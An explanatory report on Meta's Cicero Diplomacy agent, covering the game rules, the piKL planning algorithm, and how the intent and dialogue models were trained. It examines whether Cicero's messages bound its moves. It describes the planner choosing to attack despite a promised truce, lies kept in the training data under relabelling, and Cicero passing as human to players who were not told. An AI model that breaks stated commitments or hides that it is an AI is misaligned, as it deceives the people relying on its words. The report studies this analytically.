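# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent: how its messages were tied to its planned moves, and whether that amounts to commitment

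## The game of Diplomacy and the agent Cicero

Cicero is a computer program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with one another. It negotiates with people in written English and then moves its pieces on the map. Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, in *CICERO*, as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues published the full account in *Science* that December, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

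Researchers had worked on Diplomacy programs for decades. Unlike in chess or Go, a Diplomacy player has to persuade others to help, and they know the player may be lying. In Cicero, a planning module picked the moves, and a language model (a program trained on a large body of writing to produce text) composed messages to fit them. How far other players could rely on those messages depends on how the two parts were linked and on a few rules of the game.

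### The rules

In Diplomacy, which uses no dice, each of seven players controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each supply centre it controls, so players grow by taking centres. The first player to control 18, a majority, wins. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, leaving twelve unowned.

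All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a region, so a lone army's attack on another lone army fails. No power starts far ahead of the rest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's play, points out that players therefore need alliances to gain an advantage.

A turn begins with talk, most of it in private between two players. Then each player secretly writes down one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. An order can tell a unit to hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. In this report, an action is the full set of orders that one player submits for a turn.

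Support is what most of the talk is about. Suppose that England has a fleet in the North Sea, France has an army in Belgium, and a German army is holding Holland. England and France agree to take Holland for France. The orders that would do it are:

- France: A Bel–Hol
- England: F Nth S A Bel–Hol

A stands for an army and F for a fleet, and three letters name the region. A dash marks a move and S marks support. In the second line, the fleet in the North Sea supports the army in Belgium as it moves to Holland. With that support, the French attack has a strength of two against Germany's one, so the German army has to retreat.

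The plan fails if either partner does something else. If England uses the fleet elsewhere, the French army attacks alone, one against one, and stays in Belgium. If France leaves its army where it is, England has wasted the fleet's turn. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), support for a move counts only if it matches the move the other player ordered, and it does not become support for standing still. Even if both keep to the deal, a third player can usually spoil it by attacking the fleet, which cancels the support. Bakhtin and colleagues use a similar example to explain Cicero's training, in which England offers to support Belgium, France replies that Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead.

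Neither partner can check the other's orders before they are revealed, and no rule punishes a broken promise. Players may say anything, and even written agreements, in the words of Renegade Game Studios, "do not bind a player". In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia tells Germany that its army in Prussia will leave but then orders it to hold, which blocks a German army and the fleet behind it. The rules bind players only once they hand in their orders, after negotiation has ended. A player must then carry out a legal order even if they wrote it by mistake.

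Promises still have some value because the same seven players negotiate again next turn. In an exchange Meta published, Cicero was playing Germany, which was at war with France, and asked for Holland and the return of Munich. France wanted Liverpool in return and a promise that Germany would leave London alone. Cicero accepted, and France promised to leave Munich in the fall. Either side could have broken the agreement, and the only penalty would have been damage to its reputation and its prospects in the war.

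A player who reaches 18 supply centres wins outright and takes 100% of the score, but few games end this way. The games Cicero played stopped at the end of the game year 1908 if nobody had won. Each player's score was then the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66%, 23% and 11%.

### Learning to play with people

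A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take. England's policy in the example might give 60% to actions that support the French attack and 40% to actions that do not. The expected score of an action is the average of the final scores it could lead to, each weighted by its probability. For example, an action that leads to a score of 40% half the time and 10% the other half has an expected score of 25%. Cicero gets expected scores from a value function, a neural network that estimates every player's expected final score from a board position.

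A player late in the game may have 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, and the number of possible actions in a turn often exceeds 10²⁰. No program can try them all, so it needs a way to find the few worth considering.

One way is to copy people through imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, in which a neural network studies records of human games and learns to predict what a person would do in a given position. The website webDiplomacy.net supplied Meta with 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included the players' conversations, nearly 13 million messages in all. But a pure imitator is weak and easy to fool. In Meta's example, a rival tells the program they are glad it agreed to move out of Paris, when it had not agreed to do so. In the human records, messages like that appear only after a real agreement, so the imitator might move out of Paris, however bad the move.

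In self-play, a program learns without human records by repeatedly playing against copies of itself and shifting its policy towards whatever scores well. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. Chess and Go programs became superhuman through self-play.

That guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. There may be any number of conventions for working together, and people use only a few. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. A program that learned from scratch to cooperate over an open channel would almost certainly not use English. It might cooperate perfectly with copies of itself and still be useless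 to a human partner, and more computing power would not help.

The same thing happens without language. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone on versions of the game without messages ("no-press" means no talking). DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria. They then trained it for the seven-player game and had it play with agents built from human data. A single human-style agent did extremely badly among six DORAs, and a single DORA also underperformed among six human-style agents. It seems that each group had settled into its own way of playing and that outsiders did worse because they didn't share it. The human-style agents were only stand-ins for people, but real players have at least as many habits that a self-taught program would never come across.

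The remedy was to keep self-play but penalise the program for straying too far from human play. The 2022 no-press paper tested this with an agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games without messages against a pool of 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games. Cicero's designers adopted this approach and added conversation.

### Cicero's parts, in the order in which they act

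Cicero first predicts what each player is likely to do this turn, using a network trained on human games. The network's inputs are the board, the recent moves and the messages Cicero has exchanged. It has no access to messages the other players send each other.

The planning module then adjusts these estimates, using an algorithm that balances expected score against closeness to human play. A predicted move becomes less likely if it would turn out badly for the player making it. The module then picks one action for Cicero based on what it expects from the other six players. The adjustment protects the program against tricks like the one about Paris, since a flattering message may change the prediction but doesn't make a bad move any better.

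Cicero uses its plan to form an intent, a technical term here that does not imply a mental state. An intent pairs the action Cicero currently plans to play with one that the recipient of its message might plausibly take and that would benefit Cicero. It also includes a rough continuation into the next turns.

Next the language model writes several candidate messages. It has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Meta's researchers trained it first on text from the internet and then on the webDiplomacy conversations. It receives the board, the conversation so far and the intent. If the intent includes Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The planning module has already assessed whether the move is legal and wise, so the language model does not have to.

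Cicero then runs the candidate messages through a series of filters, which remove nonsense, messages that conflict with the intent, and messages that would harm its position too much, for instance by telling a neighbour where it plans to attack. It sends one of the remaining messages.

Cicero recomputes its intents each time it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, it submits the latest version of its own action as its final orders. An earlier message can still affect those orders because it is part of the conversation Cicero uses to make its next prediction.

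### The league of 2022

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Negotiation lasted five minutes a turn, which let the players finish a game within two hours. Cicero played against 82 people, and its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for them.

Bakhtin and colleagues report in *Science* that Cicero's average score was "more than double" that of its opponents. The arithmetic is correct, but the two averages are not independent, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and any gain for Cicero lowers its opponents' total. A fairer baseline is the 14.3% that each player would get if all seven were equally good. Cicero scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a large margin over 40 games.

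It also ranked in the top 10% of the participants who had played more than one game. On average score alone it came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once, and one lucky game can put anyone at the top. Among the 19 participants with five or more games, Cicero came second to a player who had averaged 35% over 11 games. So Cicero was much better than the typical player in this league, and at least one regular was probably better still. According to its authors, it reached this level with dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to.

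The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players, but nobody told the participants that there was an AI in these particular games. Usernames were hidden during play. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this information because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a human, and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to work out which power was the bot so that they could attack it. After the study, the researchers told everyone about Cicero and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations.

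During the 40 games, no player sent a message that showed they suspected an AI, though one person did wonder about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. Cicero's developers suspect that time pressure helped hide its mistakes, and that slower games, with longer and more detailed negotiations, would be harder for it.

These results date from 2022 and come from a program that could only play Diplomacy. By August 2025, general-purpose chat models could play the full game, including negotiation, without special training, in the test set-up of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). They played against other language models, so their scores do not show how they would have done in Cicero's league.

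Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 games, about 130 a game, to people who had to write their own orders before they could see Cicero's. A message was based on Cicero's actual plan when the language model wrote it, but the planning module could replace that plan before Cicero submitted its orders. The question is whether a message was a commitment, which would have ruled out a change of plan or left Cicero worse off for making one, or only a true report of what Cicero planned at that moment.

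## How the planner picks a move while staying close to human play

Meta's story about Paris shows how a flattering message can lead an imitation model into a bad move. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues measured this effect in a position where England's opening pointed towards Norway. Their imitation model gave a probability of about 94% that England would convoy an army there. They then added one message from Russia, thanking England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The same model now gave a probability of 85% to a convoy to Belgium, which Russia would have much preferred.

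They suspect that the model, like the imitator in the Paris example, got cause and effect backwards. Players send thanks because they have reached an agreement, but an opponent can steer the model by sending thanks when there was no agreement.

Cicero's planner keeps the imitation model's predictions and corrects them. Discarding the model would bring back DORA's problem, which was that its partners didn't play the way it did.

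### The piKL algorithm

The correction is the work of an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It needs an anchor policy, which is a model's prediction of what a human would play given the board and the conversation. Write τᵢ for player i's anchor policy, πᵢ for the policy the planner is working out for that player, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. piKL looks for the πᵢ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

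Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term, uᵢ, is the player's expected score. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all actions a

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that are rare under τ. It is infinite if π uses an action that has zero probability under τ. The anchor strength, λ, sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

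Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can either keep a truce or attack. The anchor policy keeps the truce with probability 0.9 and attacks with probability 0.1. The expected score is 0.14 for keeping the truce and 0.18 for attacking. The other players' policies are fixed, and λ is 0.02. If the player copies the anchor policy, there is no penalty and U is 0.144. If the player always attacks, the expected score rises to 0.18, but the divergence from the anchor policy is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.046 and U falls to 0.134. Choosing each action half the time gives a higher U than either, 0.150, because the expected score is 0.160 and the penalty is only 0.010.

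The best policy of all has an exact formula, so the planner doesn't have to hunt for it:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action a against the other players' current policies, and ∝ means the planner rescales the results to add up to 1. The planner starts with each action's human probability and raises or lowers it according to the action's value. In the example, the odds of keeping the truce are 9 × exp(−0.04/λ) to 1. That makes the chance of keeping it about 0.89 when λ is 0.3, 0.55 when λ is 0.02, and practically zero when λ is 0.001. Raising an action's expected score by λ multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, so at λ = 0.02 a gain of two percentage points is enough to do that.

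In a real turn the other players' policies are not fixed. England's support for an attack on Holland is worth more if France is likely to attack, and France's attack is worth more if England is likely to support it. So piKL works in rounds. In round t, it computes Q for every player from the policies so far, applies the formula to get a new policy for each, and mixes that into the running average:

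πᵗ = ((t − 1)/t) · πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) · πⁿᵉʷ

By the hundredth round, the newest policy has a weight of 1/100, which damps the swings. The aim is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could raise their own U by changing only their own policy.

piKL is a modified form of Hedge, an older algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done well in earlier rounds. Jacob and colleagues proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, piKL's average policies approach an equilibrium of the original game, with an error that grows with λ. The guarantees are weaker for a game like Diplomacy. One of their theorems covers any number of players and limits the average policy's long-run divergence from the anchor policy to the highest possible reward divided by λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.3, that limit is 3.3. In the truce example, predicting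 an attack with certainty gives a divergence of only 2.3, so the theorem doesn't rule that prediction out, and it is piKL's formula that keeps the prediction near human play.

During games, Cicero's formula included an extra term that flattened the policies in early rounds and shrank as the rounds went on. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, leaving the term out seems to make little difference.

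### A spread of anchor strengths

With a single λ, the planner would treat every player as equally attached to human habit. Real opponents vary, and Cicero doesn't know in advance which will stick to the usual move and which will switch whenever another move looks better. Its planner therefore used a variant called DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda"), which draws a random λ for each player in each round. The draw was uniform over six values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3.

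The table below shows the chance of keeping the truce in the example for each of the six values. The last column repeats the calculation with a much more tempting attack.

| λ | Attack worth 0.18 | Attack worth 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.031 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 0.096 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.23 |

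A single λ of about 0.016 would also give 0.43 in the first case, but in the second it would put the chance of keeping the truce below one in 20,000, which is far too low for a human player. With the spread of λ values, the planner still allows for a neighbour who keeps their word when breaking it would gain them a lot, one who hasn't noticed the opportunity, and one who attacks for a small gain.

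Before using the six λ values, Cicero multiplied them by a factor that depended on the position. To set the factor, it simulated play to the next turn of orders 100 times and measured how much the player's estimated score varied. In a typical opening position, the standard deviation is about 0.05 and the factor is close to 1. Doubling the standard deviation roughly doubles the factor, which keeps the planner closer to the anchor policy. The designers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in score when the score could change more, but they report no test of this. On the first turn, they multiplied every λ by a further factor of ten so that Cicero would expect the usual variety of human openings and play a similar range itself.

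### One turn of planning

The anchor policy in these calculations comes from a language model that Meta's researchers first trained to write Diplomacy messages and then retrained to predict orders. The model predicts all seven players' orders from one player's point of view, because Cicero has to guess what Austria, for example, will do without having read Austria's messages to Russia.

Even with this model, Cicero can't score every possible action, so it cuts the list to 35 per player. It draws 30 actions from the anchor policy. It also draws up to 1,024 from a second network, which was trained through self-play, takes less compute to run and doesn't read messages, and keeps the 30 most likely under that network. These include strong moves that people seldom play. From the combined 60, Cicero keeps the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor policy. Human play therefore shapes the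 plan before λ has any effect, because actions ranked too low at this stage are never scored.

Next Cicero predicts what the other players will do. It runs piKL separately with each of them because their conversations are private. Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria. If it ran piKL for all seven players at once, the simulated France would adjust to a conversation the real France never saw. In the separate run with Austria, the anchor policies for both Italy and Austria reflect only what those two have said to each other.

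Each run has 256 rounds. In every round, the planner draws a λ and then an action for each of the two players. Given those two actions, the dialogue-free network fills in likely actions for the other five players. The planner works out the resulting board and looks up its value for both players, which changes the probabilities for the next round. Cicero keeps only the run's predicted policy for Austria. The policy computed for Italy is in effect a guess at what Austria expects Italy to do, and Meta AI says Cicero predicts what the other players think its policy will be.

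Six separate predictions still miss the coordination between the other players, who also talk among themselves. Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero cannot know which. Suppose it predicts that France is equally likely to move to either region and that Germany is equally likely to support either move. If these predictions are treated as independent, Germany supports the wrong move half the time, which would rarely happen between two allies who have talked.

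To fix this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions from the separate predictions and reweights them. The weight is the probability of the whole combination under the dialogue-free network, which has learned how players' moves fit together, divided by the probability it would have if the players acted independently. For example, if this network gives 45% to each of the two matching pairs and 5% to each mismatched pair, independent play would give each of the four 25%. The matching pairs then get a weight of 1.8 and the mismatched pairs 0.2, so after reweighting France and Germany agree 90% of the time, which reflects the likely effect of a conversation Cicero never saw.

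Finally it picks its own action, the one with the highest value of

uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ · ln τᵢ(a), with λ = 0.003

Cicero does not choose at random at this point, and the anchor policy's weight of 0.003 is near the bottom of the range it uses for predicting others. An action that is ten times less likely than another under the anchor policy needs an expected score only 0.7 percentage points higher to be chosen. In the truce example, attacking totals 0.173 and keeping the truce 0.140, so Cicero would attack. A promise to keep the truce could count against attacking only by changing the anchor policy or the predictions of what others will do.

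The low λ protects Cicero from Russia's false thanks. Suppose the misled model gives 85% to the best convoy to Belgium and 10% to the best one to Norway. Cicero then chooses Norway if it is worth about 0.6 percentage points more. Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning "eliminates this weakness", which is a little too strong. A false message can still tip the choice between two moves of nearly equal value, and in principle it could push a good move off the list of 35. But it can no longer make Cicero blunder as long as the better move is on the list and the value function rates it higher.

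Lies about the sender's own plans are harder to handle. During play, Cicero has no separate test for deception. It relies on piKL to combine what a message suggests with what would benefit the sender. If Russia announces a move that would hurt Russia, the planner gives the announcement less weight. But the planner can't detect the lie if Russia announces a move that would benefit Russia and then plays a different one that is just as good.

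Bakhtin and colleagues show how the planner responds to three different replies in the same position. Cicero, playing France, is at war with England and has proposed that they stop fighting. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws the fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and strikes at Edinburgh. If England accepts but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

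Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games with one version of Cicero against six imitation agents. A version that read messages but sent none averaged 13.7%, and one that did neither averaged 10.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than a percentage point, so this is only weak evidence that reading messages helps.

### Where the expected scores come from

The planner looks one turn ahead. It works out the board after a given combination of actions and uses the value function to estimate how the rest of the game will go, so a mistake in the value function directly affects the plan.

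Meta's researchers trained the value function through self-play that used piKL. Training on human games alone would have given them only about 100,000 final results, and the outcome of a game is a very noisy measure of how good a position was several game years earlier. Plain self-play would have supplied as many games as the computers could run, but the values might then have been right only for players with DORA's habits.

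Simulating conversations throughout training would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers avoided this by relying on the fact that people who have talked make moves that fit together, which is visible in their orders. They trained a network to predict the actions of all seven players as a single combination, using the board and recent orders but no messages. When French attacks and German supports match in the human records, for example, the network learns to predict matching pairs. This network served as the fixed anchor policy throughout self-play.

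Self-play therefore used one anchor policy for all seven players together instead of a separate one for each. Bakhtin and colleagues call this version CoShar piKL, short for "correlated and shared". It produces an improved policy by multiplying the anchor probability of each combination of actions by exp(ΣQᵢ(aᵢ)/λ), where the sum adds up the value of each player's action to that player. With 35 actions for each player, there are more than 60 billion combinations, so the researchers used an approximation. On each turn of a training game, the program estimated the value of each player's actions from the current networks, sampled 100 combinations from the improved policy with λ set to 0.03, and played one of them. It also adjusted the policy network towards the improved policy and the value network towards the scores that this policy would bring. Over many games, both networks moved towards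 stronger play that still resembled human play.

The value function takes in the board, recent orders, the season and year, and the scoring system, but no messages. An attack on a neighbour can affect its estimate because the attack appears in the orders. But if two games match on all these inputs, it gives them the same value, even if a player has just broken a promise in one and promised nothing in the other.

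Bakhtin and colleagues tested the effect of the shared anchor policy. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, an agent using Cicero's value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one using the value function from the earlier method, which had a separate anchor policy for each player. Among search programs that acted independently, the agent with Cicero's value function scored lower, at 22% compared with 26%. One would expect this from a value function based on the assumption that other players are making deals.

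In simulated games with messages, Cicero averaged 32.0% against six imitation agents. With a value function trained only on human games, it averaged 25.8%. Scores against these opponents are a poor measure of strategy because the imitation agents respond to friendly messages almost regardless of content. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4% against them. A better test is to put one altered Cicero among six ordinary ones, which are much less swayed by such messages. In that test, the version with the human-only value function averaged 8.2%, well below the 14.3% expected of an equal player. A pure imitation agent averaged 4.5%.

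### The evidence from earlier games

When Meta built Cicero, the evidence for planning close to human play came mostly from games without conversation. Jacob and colleagues began with chess and Go, where they took networks trained to imitate people and added a standard look-ahead search, tuned to stay close to the networks' predictions. In chess, a network trained to imitate players rated around 1900 correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves without search and 54.3% with it. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Search improved playing strength much more, and the versions with it won more than 85% of their games against the networks alone. Strong human players look ahead, which may be why a model that also looks ahead predicts their moves slightly better.

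They then tested piKL in Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. In a mixed pool of eight programs, this second version had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search program without an anchor and 7.9% for the imitation model. Its advantage over imitation is clear, but its advantage over unanchored search is small, and all the opponents were programs.

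Later descriptions of piKL claim somewhat more than Jacob and colleagues found. Meta AI said in its announcement that piKL models human play better than supervised learning alone, and the *Science* supplement extends a similar claim about strong players to Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues had reported that, unlike in chess and Go, they found no clear improvement over imitation in predicting people's Diplomacy moves. Their result is still useful to a negotiator, because the planner played far better than the imitator and predicted people's moves equally well.

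Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus against people in the 2022 no-press tournament, where they entered four agents for 50 games each. The two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different spreads of λ, averaged 27% and 26%. DORA, trained without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. The fourth agent, trained to play the best reply to a pure imitation of human play, averaged 23%. Each average has a standard error of three or four points, so the tournament strongly supports using human data in some form but doesn't show whether piKL is better than a simple best reply to imitated humans. Diplodocus had a larger lead in a bigger test among programs, averaging 28% to 29% against the best-reply agent's 18%.

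Three expert players also reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which version. The expert who favoured the version with the weaker anchor in training wrote that it "does seem to reassess alliances every turn" and so sometimes wasted the goodwill it had built up. That agent planned each turn afresh, as Cicero later did, but it sent no messages, so it was not breaking any stated promises.

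### Later uses of the method

Researchers have since used piKL to train other Diplomacy programs. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model to choose orders one unit at a time. Their training data came from games played by DipNet, an older imitation agent. They used piKL to calculate the value of each action, with DipNet as the anchor policy. The agent outscored Cicero in games without messages and used, by their estimate, 1.5% as much training data. It does not negotiate, so the comparison covers only Cicero's play on the board.

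Others have applied piKL to language. *The Consensus Game* (2023) treats two parts of a language model, one that generates answers and one that judges them, as players, and uses piKL to bring them towards agreement while keeping each near its original policy. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) uses the algorithm to model how people read more into a remark than its literal meaning.

The broader idea of self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour has spread to driving, where a car trained by self-play alone may drive safely among copies of itself but confuse everyone else. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added such a penalty to a standard training method, using an anchor policy learned from 30 minutes of recorded driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and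 a pinch of human data*, credit the Diplomacy work and applied the idea at a far larger scale, training for 20 billion steps of simulated driving. They rewarded the program only for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road.

Without an anchor, the cars caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenes. With an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving, the rate fell to 0.7%, and with three hours, to 0.6%. The best imitation system tested had learned from 52 days of driving and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. However, cars with the 30-minute anchor left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the unanchored cars. The other vehicles in these tests followed recorded human paths and could not react, so the figures measure how well the program fits in with what people did, but not how people would respond to it.

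## How the language model was trained to speak about a given plan

The planner produces a list of orders, which the language model has to turn into messages. A model trained only on old conversations can write messages that sound right but have nothing to do with the orders. Alexander Miller, who managed research engineers on the project, said in SuperDataScience's podcast interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023) that such a model would suggest convoying a fleet, which the rules don't allow, or moving a unit to a region it could not reach.

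Meta's researchers wanted a model that would take a plan as one of its inputs and write a message to suit it, so they needed training examples that paired messages with plans. The webDiplomacy records contain players' messages and the orders they eventually submitted, but not what they were planning when they sent each message. The researchers had to infer those plans for nearly 13 million messages.

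### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that its sender and recipient will most likely take if they exchange no more messages. These actions run from the current turn through the next movement turn. If England asks France for support into Belgium, the intent is the orders they would probably give if negotiation ended as soon as France had read the request.

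The researchers considered richer definitions of an intent, which could have singled out a few orders to discuss, included the moves of third players, or set a tone. They decided against these because such intents would have been harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose. They acknowledge that the simpler definition gives Cicero little control over when to ask a question, explain a move or reveal information.

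### Why the submitted orders make poor labels

Labeling each message with the orders that the two players submitted at the end of the turn is simple, but the labels are wrong if the players changed their plans after the message. In the exchange about Belgium and Holland, England first offers to help the French army stay in Belgium, then agrees to support its attack from there instead. This method would label England's first offer with the order to support the attack.

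Lies are a worse problem. Suppose England promises France support and then uses the fleet elsewhere. With the submitted orders as the label, the language model would learn that promising support is appropriate when the plan is to withhold it. With enough mismatched examples of either kind, it might also learn to ignore the plan, because the plan would poorly predict what people wrote.

### Removing the likely lies

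The researchers trained a separate language model, the intent model, to predict the orders that followed a conversation. They left out the turns in which someone had probably lied. Because the remaining examples mostly show people keeping their promises, the model should predict the support that England promised, even though the promise was false.

To find the lies, the researchers relied on the fact that victims complain. They made a list of reproaches, such as "you lied to me last turn", and used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player would be to send one at the start of the next turn. The lie score of a turn is

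L = max over i and j of Σ Pᵢⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over all m in M

M is the list of reproaches, Dₜ is the turn's dialogue, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation at the start of the next turn, when everyone has seen the orders. Pᵢⱼ is the probability that player i sends message m to player j. Because the score takes the maximum over all pairs of players, one likely reproach gives the whole turn a high score. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

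This method needs no examples of known lies, but it measures how likely a complaint is, which isn't quite the same as how likely a lie is. A player who meant a promise and later dropped it can expect the same complaints as one who never meant it. The difference hardly matters for labelling, since the orders don't match the words in either case. The score could miss lies that people seldom complain about and lies that the next turn doesn't expose, such as a false report of what a third player said. The 5% is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie.

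According to the *Science* supplement, Meta's researchers used the "truthful" subset to train the intent model, which then annotated every message in the training data. The dialogue model learned from all of these messages, including the lies. Later accounts overstate the filter's role. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, cites the subset as evidence of Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest, and describes it as data on which Meta trained Cicero. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and states that Meta's researchers explicitly excluded deceptive training data.

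The lies stayed in the training data, but with different labels. England's false promise was paired with the support it described, so it became an example of how to announce support truthfully. If the intent model predicted the betrayal instead, the dialogue model was trained on an example of deception. The filter was meant to make such cases rare.

This approach yielded few training messages paired with a plan to attack the recipient, because people who plan to attack a neighbour seldom tell them so. Bakhtin and colleagues report that when Cicero planned a hostile move, it sometimes gave the language model an intent unlike those in its training data.

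### Stopping the conversation at the message

To account for changes of plan, the researchers hid all later messages from the intent model when it annotated a message. The model predicted the sender's orders from all of the sender's conversations up to that point. It predicted the recipient's orders from only the messages the two players had exchanged by then, so that it would treat the recipient as coordinating with the sender alone.

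A conversation that stops halfway often ends with an unanswered proposal, and the model might then predict that the proposal was not carried out. The researchers therefore added two invented messages at the end, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." With these messages, the intent for England's opening offer is that the North Sea fleet supports Belgium and the French army holds there. When England later agrees to support the attack on Holland, the intent for that message is the orders for the attack.

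The invented messages make the labels depart from the formal definition. If England asks France for something that no sensible player would give, France would most likely refuse, but the label tends to show France agreeing. A lie is also labelled with the orders it describes, even if the sender was more likely to do something else. In practice, an intent is closer to what a message proposes than to what the players would probably have done. This suited the researchers, who wanted the plan and the words to match as closely as possible.

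Meta's researchers tested the annotations on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand. For example, they labelled "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" as A Mun–Bur. A basic version of the intent model predicted the labelled orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a network already trained to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies raised it to 97%. The last gain is about eight messages, so the test is too small to show precisely how much removing likely lies helped.

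It also covers only messages that mention particular orders, and many Diplomacy messages don't. Annotators for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* examined 8,878 utterances from other human games and found that 4,412, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no information about moves. Only 598 gave complete information, and most of the rest left out details like the type or location of a unit. For messages like these, the intent is largely a guess at what the players would do, and the words are only loosely tied to it.

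### Training the dialogue model

With the annotations in place, the researchers could train the model that writes Cicero's messages. The 2.7-billion-parameter network had already learned to restore deliberately damaged passages of internet text. They then trained it on the webDiplomacy conversations, holding back 20,563 messages for checking. For each message, training reduces the quantity

−Σ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x, z), summed over all k

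Here yₖ is the k-th token of the message (a word or part of a word), z is the intent, and x is the rest of the model's input. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that the person wrote. Since z is part of the input, the model can reduce the sum by learning which words go with which plans.

The other inputs include the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, the game's settings and the time since the last message. They also include a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly the top fifth of players. During play, Cicero always set this rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

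In a made-up training example in the supplement, set in the fall of 1902, Turkey is writing to Austria. The intent has four orders for Turkey and five for Austria. One order moves a Turkish fleet from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea, and another has an Austrian fleet in Greece support the move. The intent continues into the next spring and includes a new Austrian army in Trieste. The message the model must learn to write asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea and adds that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. It refers to only two of the nine orders for the current turn. So the model learns from people which parts of a plan to mention and how to phrase them.

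The records contain many writing styles, and at the start of a game there is no conversation to set the tone. For its first message, Cicero therefore added two sample messages to the history that the model read, both written by Diplomacy experts and addressed to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, the judges preferred the messages written with these samples 73% of the time. The samples affected how friendly and fluent a message was, while the intent still controlled its subject.

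### One position, three plans

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrated the effect of intents with one position in which Cicero plays England. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each plan.

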